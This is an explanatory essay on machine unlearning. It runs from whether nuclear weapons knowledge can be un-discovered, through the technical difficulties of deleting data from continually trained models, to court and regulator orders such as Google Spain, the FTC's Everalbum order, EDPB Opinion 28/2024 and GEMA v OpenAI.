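The people who remade Fogbank knew from the start that it could be made, because others had made it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone trying to reinvent the bomb would have the same advantage. The Soviet government had only a modest research effort until 1945, but after Hiroshima it made the bomb a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 undermined the view, held in France, that only a superpower could afford to try. The knowledge that a bomb can be built is hard to lose because it fits in one sentence and takes no skill to pass on. A later programme can also save effort by concentrating on approaches that have already worked.

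Documents survive too. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes a classified library where staff preserve and digitise materials from the beginning of the American programme. Public documents can also be useful. In the 1960s, Livermore gave three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design access only to unclassified information, to see whether they could produce a credible design. They did, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they only had to design a bomb, not build one, and Britain's scientists had faced years of work even though they already knew what the finished bomb should be like.

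Later programmes can also buy tools that earlier ones had to make. By the mid-1990s, it was easy to buy computers as fast as those the American laboratories had in the early 1970s. Iraq had plenty of money and computing power, and it bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies. But it hadn't built a bomb by 1991, some fifteen years after it started. One assessment called its lack of skilled people its "Achilles heel". An Israeli air raid in 1981 also set it back. Iraq's experience suggests that the tools of the time didn't replace skill, but it can't show how much of that skill more advanced tools might replace.

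Some of the necessary skills would also survive outside weapons programmes, in nuclear power and in other military industries. MacKenzie and Spinardi can't rule out that a cruder weapon would take less skill than the ones they studied.

After these concessions, their thesis is mainly about delay. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things and may make an unstable situation more stable. If reinventing the bomb took long enough, other countries might detect the attempt before it succeeded. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and attitudes, and that the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part of this.

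### Four ways to un-discover something

Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, who writes that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Ford allows that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. Both claims can be true, because un-discovering the bomb could mean at least four things.

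Un-discovering a fact could mean that it stops being true. No law of physics is known to have done so. Un-discovery doesn't require this, because discovering a fact doesn't make it true, and atoms could be split before anyone knew it. Practical instructions, however, can stop working. A recipe may fail after a supplier closes or a material changes, even if everyone still has a copy.

It could also mean that nobody knows the fact any more. This can happen to skills, as it did to flint working in industrial societies, but it is much harder to imagine for something as widely published as the possibility of an atomic bomb. We also couldn't give an example of a fact that had vanished completely, because nobody would know about it. Basu made the same point about a perfectly successful purge.

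A third possibility is that people still know about something but nobody can use the knowledge. Fogbank was in this position in 2007, when the NNSA knew what it wanted to make but couldn't produce a usable batch. This sort of loss happens, but it may last only until somebody spends enough to reverse it. Deciding not to use a technology is different. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points out that people can abandon bad ideas without forgetting them. A country that had abandoned the bomb but kept its designers could reverse that decision, and would have much less to relearn than a country that had lost them.

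Finally, it is common for one person or organisation to lack knowledge that others have. Britain couldn't build a bomb in 1947 although the United States could, and a laboratory may lose a skill when the last person who has it retires. Removing knowledge from one AI model is un-discovery only in this last sense. The knowledge doesn't have to disappear elsewhere, though the model may be able to reconstruct it, and older copies of the model may still contain it. The claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb is most convincing in the first two senses, so it is a poor reason to think that knowledge can't be removed from one model.

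## Deletion from a model that keeps learning

Removing knowledge from a model is easier to define if the model stays the same afterward, but many systems keep changing. A shop may update its recommendations every night with the day's purchases, and a hospital may add new patients' data to its model every month. By the time someone asks for deletion, other people's data and deletions have changed the model too.

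Only some of the ways a chatbot changes raise this problem. Developers train a language model in stages and usually release it as a version with fixed parameters. The chatbot may still answer differently tomorrow because it has searched the web or looked up a stored note about the user. The company can delete such a note like any other record, without changing the parameters. Deletion is harder when the company builds the next version from the old parameters, because whatever they retained of the deleted data may pass into the new model. If the company trains from scratch, it can leave that data out. If it trains on conversations in which the chatbot used a stored note, the note may also affect the parameters.

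### Two histories without one record

Suppose a patient withdraws after two years of monthly updates. The hospital could replay all the updates in their original order without her record, producing an edited history. It could also ask what would have happened if her record had never existed. In this alternative history, the hospital might have collected different data, because a model's predictions affect what doctors do.

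The edited history and the alternative history can lead to very different models. Imagine a model that predicts risk by averaging the scores of earlier patients. Its first three records are 2, 3 and 10, so it predicts 5. Because this is above the hospital's threshold of 4, the hospital screens two more people, who score 7 and 8. The model now predicts 6. Then the patient who scored 10 withdraws. In the edited history, the model averages 2, 3, 7 and 8, and predicts 5. In the alternative history, the first prediction would have been 2.5, the hospital would have screened nobody, and the model would still predict 2.5.

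The edited history seems right here. The two people who were screened haven't withdrawn, and their scores are accurate, so it would be odd to make the hospital throw them away. The alternative history is more attractive when the later data repeat what the model learned from the deleted data. Suppose the chatbot that learned the fraud allegations about Dorian, the gardener, repeats them to a blogger. The blogger publishes them, and the developer trains the next version on the blog. Replaying the training without the original forum posts would still produce a model that learned the slander. Cao and Yang's notion of lineage included a model's predictions, so it would seem to cover the blog post, but their test of success covers it only if somebody adds the post to the forget set.

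If the hospital has kept its data, its program and the order of the updates, the edited history has a definite result, apart from the chance involved in any training. The alternative history depends on facts that no log contains, such as which tests doctors would have ordered and what those tests would have shown. A fixed rule settles this in the example, but real doctors don't follow such a rule, so there may be no way to find out what they would have done, and there may be no fact about it. If the hospital promises deletion without specifying which history it means, it hasn't said whether the model should predict 5 or 2.5.

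### People who withdraw because of the model

The model's history also includes deletion requests, and the deleted record may have caused some of them. A deletion request is adaptive if it depends on what earlier versions of the model revealed. For example, people may withdraw their data because they have heard that an attacker can identify them from the model.

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) show that adaptive requests can expose a record even after a perfect deletion. The model in their example is the sum of its records. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record withdraws. Otherwise, everyone with a non-negative record withdraws.

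| Original records | Published sum | Records withdrawn | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 |

The two databases differ only in the middle record, which is −1 in one and 1 in the other. Its owner withdraws in both cases. The new sum is exactly what recalculating from the remaining record would give, but anyone who knows how people react can tell from that sum alone whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

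The new sum matches the edited history in both cases, but it matches the alternative history in only one. Without the middle record, the database would have contained −2 and 2. Their sum is zero, so the owner of the 2 would have withdrawn, leaving −2. The new sum is also −2 if the middle record was 1, but it is 2 if the middle record was −1. The new sum excludes the deleted record but still depends on it, because that record affected who stayed.

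Chourasia and Shah also prove a more general result about an adversary who can design the rule by which people make requests, but who never sees the requests or any earlier model. For some procedures that meet the strictest existing definition, this adversary can identify a record deleted at step $i$ from a single later model, with probability at least

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{i-3}$$

At the tenth step, this is over 99%.

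Real people don't coordinate their withdrawals this closely, and a realistic leak would be less certain. Suppose researchers identify one man in a model's training data, and he and many others from his ethnic group then withdraw. Someone who notices that the next model has learned little about that group may guess that the man belonged to it.

Chourasia and Shah conclude that no guarantee based on a comparison with retraining can protect deleted records. That is right if deletion is supposed to prevent other people from inferring what a record contained. But this is a lot to ask of a company, because other people's behaviour can reveal what the record contained even without a model. If the company promised only the model that retraining on the edited history would produce, it keeps its promise by delivering that model.

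### Requests that undo a random choice

Some methods fail even the standard of the edited history when deletion requests are adaptive. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* gives an example of this failure in SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data.

Suppose the training data contain two copies of every example. A company divides them at random into three parts and makes a lookup table from each part. Each table returns the label of any example in its part and nothing useful for the rest. The system gives the right answer if at least two of the three tables return it. This happens when the two copies are in different parts, which is true of about two thirds of the examples.

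People then delete exactly the examples the system gets right. Each remaining example has both copies in the same part, so only one table returns its label and the system gets it wrong. If the company retrained from scratch, it would divide the remaining data at random again, and the system would get about two thirds of the examples right. The tables have kept nothing of the deleted examples, but the division of the remaining data is no longer random, because the deletions depended on how the data was originally divided.

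The researchers found a similar effect in neural networks trained on three collections of small pictures, when an attacker could inspect every model. For each picture, they guessed that the model most confident of the right label had trained on it. They deleted the pictures that seemed to belong to half of the models, then checked whether those models had become less accurate than the others. This should happen half the time after full retraining, but it happened more often with SISA.

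Procedures that make no random choices, or make them only after a request arrives, don't have this weakness. Other procedures can hide their random choices by adding noise to what they publish. In the experiments, adding modest noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. The theorem in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* requires much more noise, and the researchers admit that its constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

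Full retraining would fix this failure but not the one in Chourasia and Shah's example, where the company has in effect already retrained on the remaining data.

### What a company keeps to itself

Chourasia and Shah's other objection applies even when requests aren't adaptive. Some unlearning procedures save partial results or secret copies of the model so that later deletions take less computation. Neel and colleagues' weaker guarantee covers only published models, so this hidden state may retain information about a deleted record and affect every later release.

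Suppose the hidden state still records whether a withdrawn patient had diabetes. Each new release contains one yes-or-no detail that matches this fact with probability 55%, compared with 50% in a retrained model. Each release on its own then satisfies the usual definition with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.105 and $\delta$ of zero, which sounds strict. But if the errors are independent, someone who collects 1,000 releases and takes the majority answer will be right about 99.9% of the time. A company that updates its model every night would publish that many in under three years.

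Chourasia and Shah prove that such a leak is possible for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small. They therefore require deletion procedures to keep no secret state that deleted records might have influenced. This matters more for a model that keeps learning than for one released once, because a guarantee about a single release provides little assurance about a thousand releases.

### Limiting what the requests can reveal

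Chourasia and Shah handle adaptive requests with differential privacy, which ensures that replacing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, usually by adding random noise during training. If the first model would have looked much the same whatever a patient's record contained, the requests people make after seeing that model can't depend much on her record either.

In the example with the sums, changing the middle record from −1 to 1 changes the sum by 2, so the noise would have to be large compared with 2. Noise that large would make a sum of three records useless, but it would hardly matter for a sum of a million records.

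The protection weakens as people see more models. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ be the limit on what a model reveals about a deleted record when requests are not adaptive, and $\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}$ the limit on what it reveals about any record still in use. Chourasia and Shah measure both with a variant of the usual $\varepsilon$. If the people making requests have seen $p$ earlier models, the limit for deleted records becomes

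$$\varepsilon_{\text{del}} + p\,\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}$$

With values of 0.1 and 0.05, the upper bound on the leak is 0.6 after ten models and 5.1 after a hundred. The true leak may be smaller, but a company that keeps publishing models can't rely on this bound indefinitely. Noise is also necessary. Chourasia and Shah prove that if models reveal too much about the records still in use, no procedure can protect deleted records from adaptive requests.

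They want a stricter limit on what a model reveals about people who have withdrawn than on what it reveals about everyone else. Differential privacy alone sets the same limit for everyone, so they don't treat it as a substitute for deletion. Their procedure continues training the current model on the remaining records, with added noise. This noise protects those records and helps erase what the model learned from the deleted ones.

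Chourasia and Shah count a deletion as successful if the treated model is hard to distinguish from the output of some procedure that never received the deleted record or any request it influenced. Any such procedure will do, so nobody has to know what doctors or customers would have done without the record. An untrained model passes this test, so Chourasia and Shah also require accuracy.

### The same data in a different order

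Even if deleting a record means replaying the model's history without it, the right result may depend on the order in which the model learned its data. Take a model with a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record it learns. If it learns 8, 2 and 4 in that order, the parameter goes to 4, then 3, then 3.5. If it learns 4, 8 and 2, the parameter goes to 2, then 5, then 3.5 again. If the company then has to delete the 8, replaying the first sequence without it gives 2.5, and replaying the second gives 2. A company that has the model and all the records but has lost their order can't tell which of these two values is right.

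In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models, for methods that use only the trained model and the forget set. One of these is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely.

The researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets in turn. The datasets covered following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The researchers made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three datasets in the same order. Then they tried to make every version unlearn the refusals.

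The comparison is well designed because leaving out the refusals always gives the same three datasets in the same order, so all four versions have the same retraining reference. If the treated versions differ clearly from one another, at most one of them can match that reference.

The results differed with the order of learning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one round of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In every case but one, unlearning was slowest immediately after learning. The side effects also varied with the order, and in the largest models the effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by over 20%.

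Yu and colleagues also taught a smaller Llama model two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe questions. They repeated the training in six different orders, each time making the model unlearn one of the harmful wordings afterward. Only that wording became unlikely after four of the orders, while both did after the other two. The same unlearning procedure can therefore remove an answer or only one way of phrasing it, depending on the order of the earlier training.

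Their mathematical analysis, which covers a simpler linear model, explains why small differences grow. For example, two versions of the earlier one-parameter model might have values of 3 and 3.5. To unlearn the 8, a developer repeatedly moves each parameter away from 8 by a tenth of its current distance from 8. Each step makes the gap between the two versions 10% larger, so after twenty steps it grows from 0.5 to about 3.4.

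Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can't guarantee a match with retraining if it uses only the forget set and ignores the order of training. They call the retrained model an "ill-posed" target for such methods. The target is well defined in their experiments, but the methods lack the information to reach it. Their result doesn't apply to methods that use the retained data or prepare for deletion during training. They also didn't measure how far each treated model was from the retrained one, so the best treated models may have come fairly close.

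### Forgetting that nobody asked for

Models that keep learning also lose things people want them to keep. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe decline in a model's performance on earlier tasks as it learns new ones. In the one-parameter model, each new record halves the influence of all earlier ones. The 8 contributes 4 to the parameter just after the model learns it, and about 0.004 ten records later.

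Forgetting through continued training is a poor substitute for unlearning because it isn't selective. Everything else the model learned at the same time as an old record fades too, while a record that arrived yesterday keeps most of its influence, even if its owner withdraws consent today. Poor performance on old data also doesn't show that its influence has gone, since Plantinga and colleagues' speech models relearned their lost first language unusually fast.

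Developers therefore try to prevent catastrophic forgetting, and this makes deletion harder. One common approach penalises each update for moving the parameters far from their previous values. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse the effect of this penalty. In the simplest case, each new task reduces the remaining influence of an earlier one to at most a fraction

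$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

of what it was. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\mu$ measures how steeply the error on the new task rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The model with one parameter corresponds to $\lambda = \mu$, so $\rho$ is one half, and about 0.1% of the influence remains after ten tasks. If the penalty is three times as strong, $\rho$ is 0.75 and about 5.6% remains. The penalty protects the effect of data the company has to delete along with the knowledge it wants to keep.

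Hu and colleagues measured success against the edited history, in which the same procedure learns the remaining tasks in their original order. They split the CIFAR-100 images into 30 tasks, which a classifier learned one after another while deletion requests arrived. The simplest method they tested let the effect of old tasks fade. A more accurate one saved information about each task's update and how a change would affect later training, then used it to estimate what the parameters would have been without the deleted tasks. They tested a detailed and a simplified version of this correction.

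| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) | Distance from retrained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Detailed correction | 269 | 5,679 | 0.0087 |
| Simplified correction | 284 | 1,130 | 0.0094 |
| Fading alone | 261 | 974 | 0.0835 |

The simplified correction seems to offer the best trade-off. It brings the parameters nearly as close to the retrained ones as the detailed correction does, uses about a fifth of the memory, and takes less than a third as long as retraining. However, the part of the network being trained had only about 420,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

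The order of the requests also affects the error, which stays smaller if each request concerns only tasks learned since the last deletion. When requests concerned older tasks, the final error of the detailed correction was about twice as large, even though the same tasks were deleted. Earlier corrections had already affected everything the classifier learned afterwards, so there were more effects to account for in later corrections.

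Hu and colleagues obtain the formal guarantee by adding noise before publishing the model, which masks the remaining difference from a retrained one. The company continues training from an internal copy without this noise, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the copy may retain information about deleted data. This is the hidden state that Chourasia and Shah worry about. Hu and colleagues offer a stricter version of their procedure that also covers the internal copy.

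### Deleted classes that return

Repeated deletion can cause problems even if a model learns nothing new between requests. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed nine classes from an image classifier, three per request. After each request, they tested whether the classifier could still recognise the classes already removed.

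The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the first three classes, for CIFAR-100 and for a set of face photographs in which each class is one person. NegGrad trains the classifier to increase its loss on the forget set. SalUn trains it on random labels for the forget set, changing only the parameters that matter most for that data.

| Method | CIFAR-100, after removal | CIFAR-100, after next request | Faces, after removal | Faces, after next request |
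|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 36.3% | 92.4% |

The second round of unlearning was an accidental relearning test. It used no pictures from the first three classes, so the information that came back must have remained in the parameters. The researchers' own method, SAFER, kept accuracy on these classes at zero by pushing the score of each removed class below the scores of the others. Zero accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone, because this method could be suppressing it.

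Park and colleagues also found that some methods gradually destroyed the classifier's accuracy on the faces it was supposed to retain. With one of them, SSD, that accuracy fell from 85% after the first request to 23% after the second and 2% after the third.

Rising accuracy on deleted data isn't always a failure, though. In another test, the classifier sorted people into age groups, and the requests removed individual people's photographs. A classifier retrained without someone's photographs can often still guess their age, and the retrained classifiers were right about 62% to 67% of the time on people removed by earlier requests. SalUn's accuracy on such people rose from 28% after the second request to 52% after the third, which was an improvement because it moved closer to the retrained classifiers' accuracy.

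Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, followed much longer sequences of requests and found that classifiers seemed to lose their ability to forget. In one experiment, each request removed a random 1% of the training pictures. Averaged over five methods, accuracy on the last set removed was about 33.2% higher than when the same method removed only one set. When they removed whole classes instead, SalUn kept working on new requests, but many of the classes it had already removed became recognisable again.

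Shi and colleagues explain both problems with a simplified linear model. Different requests often push the parameters in some of the same directions. If every request enlarges the accumulated change in those directions by a factor of at least $1 + g$, then after $n$ requests it has grown by at least

$$(1+g)^n$$

With $g = 0.1$ and 60 requests, that is a factor of about 300, which would make the classifier unusable. To avoid this, the classifier must either change less in those directions, so that new deletions have little effect, or move back along them, which partly reverses old deletions. In the experiments, the parameter changes did shrink as the deletions began to fail.

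The result for random pictures is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues count lower accuracy on deleted pictures as better, but a retrained classifier would still recognise many of them, as it would the photograph of the tabby. Higher accuracy might therefore mean that the deletion had failed, or that an earlier method had removed too much. The classes that came back are clearer evidence, because a classifier that has never trained on a class can't name it.

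Retraining after every request avoided these failures in Park and colleagues' tests. A company without the resources to do that could retrain at intervals and use a method that needs less computation in between. The procedure in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* similarly tracks how much the published answers have revealed about its random choices, and retrains everything when the total reaches a limit. Full retraining removes the errors left by earlier deletions, but the new model still learns from any data that people produced because of earlier models.

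## What courts and regulators have ordered erased

A court or regulator that orders a company to erase something has to specify what the company must do, whereas researchers can choose the definition of unlearning that suits their experiment. The company may face a fine if it doesn't comply. The best-known orders range from removing one link to destroying every model a company had built from certain photographs.

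### One link in one list of results

In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* twice announced the auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. In 2009, long after he had settled them, a Google search for his name still led to the announcements. He wanted the newspaper to take the pages down and Google to stop linking to them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Spain's data protection authority refused to act against the newspaper because the labour ministry had ordered the announcements.

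His complaint against Google reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose ruling in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) established the right to be forgotten. The CJEU's press release, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014), explains that a person can ask a search engine to remove a link from the results for their name, and can take the matter to the authorities if it refuses. The person's privacy normally outweighs the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that name. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes an exception when the public has a stronger interest, for instance because of the person's role in public life.

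The newspaper's page could stay online, and a search for other words could still lead to it. So the ruling requires suppression only in searches for Costeja's name, which is closer to what Basu calls siloing than to erasure. The great advantage of this remedy is that compliance is easy to check, because Costeja could type his name into Google and look at the results without access to the company's computers.

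The case also made his debts famous. The judgment and the press release both name him, and lawyers have retold the story ever since. If a language model's training data includes articles about European privacy law, it probably contains the story many times. Deleting the two newspaper pages from that data would make almost no difference to what the model learns about his debts. Most of the other sources exist only because he asked for the links to be removed.

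### Destroying the models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went much further in 2021. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, the FTC alleged that the company deceived users about its use of face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. It had also used the photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under another name. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

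The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* lists three things that the company had to destroy.

1. Within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts by the date of the order.
2. Within 90 days, all face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation by then. A face embedding is data, such as a list of numbers, derived from an image of someone's face.
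3. Within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from users of Ever. Biometric information includes ordinary pictures of people's faces.

The third item makes no exception for photos from users who had agreed to everything, although JOLT Digest describes it as covering models built from photos that Everalbum obtained deceptively. Under the FTC's order, a single picture was enough to require deleting the whole model, including what it had learned from other sources. By the retraining standard, deleting one ordinary picture, such as the tabby on the sofa, may change almost nothing.

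The order didn't require Everalbum to delete the photos of people who still had accounts, and the company could train new models on them if those people gave informed consent. The order required the company to delete some data and destroy the models, but it didn't require anyone to work out what a model had retained.

It is still somewhat unclear what the third item covers. If Everalbum had used an old model to label new photographs and then trained a second model on the labels, it isn't obvious whether the second model would have been developed "in part" using the users' faces. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether the order destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only their implementation. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* points to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, that covered "any algorithms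 or equations" derived from the data. The Foundation had thought the Everalbum order was probably the first time the FTC required a company to delete work product derived from improperly obtained data.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. If another law required the company to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. These measures give employees good reasons not to lie, but neither they nor a technical proof of deletion can rule out a hidden copy.

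### When a model counts as anonymous

European privacy regulators have to consider whether a model contains personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. In September 2024, the Irish regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which tries to keep the national regulators consistent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model isn't always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody can pick out a particular record.

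For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model or obtains it, intentionally or not, by querying the model. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

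Whether a model is anonymous therefore depends on more than its parameters. The EDPB says that regulators might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. The same model could be anonymous on a private server and lose that status when the company publishes it or when somebody invents a better attack. For a published model, reasonable means might well include further training, which brought back most of the supposedly forgotten dates in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

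A model can pass this test without matching the retraining reference, and vice versa. Suppose one patient's record has made a hospital's model slightly better at predicting diabetes, but nobody could learn anything about her from the model. It might count as anonymous even though it differs from one trained without her record. If she withdraws and the hospital retrains without her record, the deletion is perfect, but the new model may still reveal data about some of the other 9,999 patients.

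Testing alone can't show that a model is anonymous. The EDPB acknowledges that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It therefore expects companies to document how they chose their data, trained the model and tested it. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the regulator hasn't extracted anything from the model.

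Unlearning has a small part in the Opinion, where the EDPB mentions it among optional measures that may help a company justify its use of personal data. One such measure is letting people report memorised data so that the company can try unlearning techniques. Another is using techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", a phrase that combines the two goals Cooper and colleagues separate. When a company has used personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. They may consider the possibility of retraining when they decide whether destroying the model would be proportionate.

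The EDPB also considers a company that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the company can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the original breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. The FTC didn't give Everalbum this option. It ordered the company to delete its models because of the photos used to train them, regardless of what the models still contained.

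### Nine song lyrics

Two copyright rulings in November 2025 seem to conflict on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In the first case, GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's words or chorus were, and it gave recognisable lyrics without searching the web.

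OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers, and illustrated this with thirteen small puzzles whose answers, strung together, produced lines from two of the songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), Munich's regional court (LG München I) was unconvinced because GEMA's questions contained no such help. It also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised them.

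The court then held that a memorised lyric is a copy under German law, which defines a copy as any physical form of a work from which someone can make the work perceptible again, with technical equipment if necessary. It compared the models with MP3 files, which discard part of the original sound, and with JPEG files, which scatter a picture's information throughout the file. The court did not require anyone to identify the parameters that held a particular lyric. It added that a copy would exist even if perceiving it required full access to the parameters, though it cited a legal commentary that disagrees.

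However, the court accepted that developers may extract information about grammar, common expressions and word choice from the lyrics, and that this information may end up in the parameters, because copyright doesn't protect it. The retraining reference is stricter, because it also covers capabilities derived from the lyrics. But the court found that copyright protected even four lines of one song, 15 words in all.

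The order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models. It separately prohibits OpenAI from reproducing them or making them available in its chatbot's answers. Each violation is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000. The first prohibition requires something like knowledge removal, because it applies regardless of where the model got the words. The second requires only suppression, which a filter could achieve.

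The court didn't order OpenAI to destroy the models or tell it how to comply. It refused OpenAI a six-month transition period because the company had known of the complaint for over a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. The court also noted that OpenAI could buy a licence. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering infrastructure in Germany. If that is right, OpenAI might satisfy the first prohibition by moving the models to another country, without changing their parameters.

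GEMA can check the model's answers by asking for the lyrics again. Compliance with the first prohibition is much harder to check, because a model that refuses may still contain the lyrics, and GEMA would need access to the parameters to run a relearning test.

### A model that stores no photographs

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, it also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability AI suppressed them by blocking the prompts that produced them.

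Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and didn't claim that the model stored its photographs. The judge accepted that there was evidence of training on Getty's works, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports, but rejected the argument. She held that the parameters don't store the works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She therefore had no reason to order any deletion from the model on this ground.

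The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court saw transcripts of a language model reciting particular lyrics. The London case concerned an image generator, and the claimant didn't allege that the model stored anything. Both findings could be correct, because a model may memorise a song that appears on many websites and retain nothing recognisable of a photograph it processed once. The London judge did clearly reject the idea that a model is an infringing copy just because of how it was made, which puts the ruling closer to the EDPB's approach than to the FTC's.

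Neither ruling is final. The Munich case was still before a higher court in September 2026, although GEMA can enforce either prohibition in the meantime if it deposits €200,000 as security. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal in the London case that was pending in May 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case, then before the CJEU, that might clarify how to interpret the EU rules.

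### Deleting and blocking

In *Machine Unlearning*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) describes a shift from recording information to a "delete culture", in which people make information unavailable or inaccessible because they find it unacceptable or undesirable, even if it is legal. Deleting information makes it unavailable and blocking it makes it inaccessible, a distinction much like Michaelian's for memories. Floridi thinks deleting information from trained models is hard, but that unlearning could eventually make it practical and so better protect privacy and intellectual property. He also warns that people could misuse, overuse or underuse unlearning.

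Google Spain involved blocking, and Everalbum involved unselective deletion. Unlearning would be most useful for orders like the first Munich prohibition, where the alternatives are to retrain the model, buy a licence or withdraw the model. But a method that only made the lyrics hard to reach wouldn't satisfy a court that considers them copied even if finding them requires full access to the parameters.

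Floridi's worry about overuse also applies more strongly to deletion than to blocking. After Google removes a link, a journalist can still find the newspaper's page with a different search. If a politician got an old scandal deleted from a widely used model, its users would have no sign that anything was missing.
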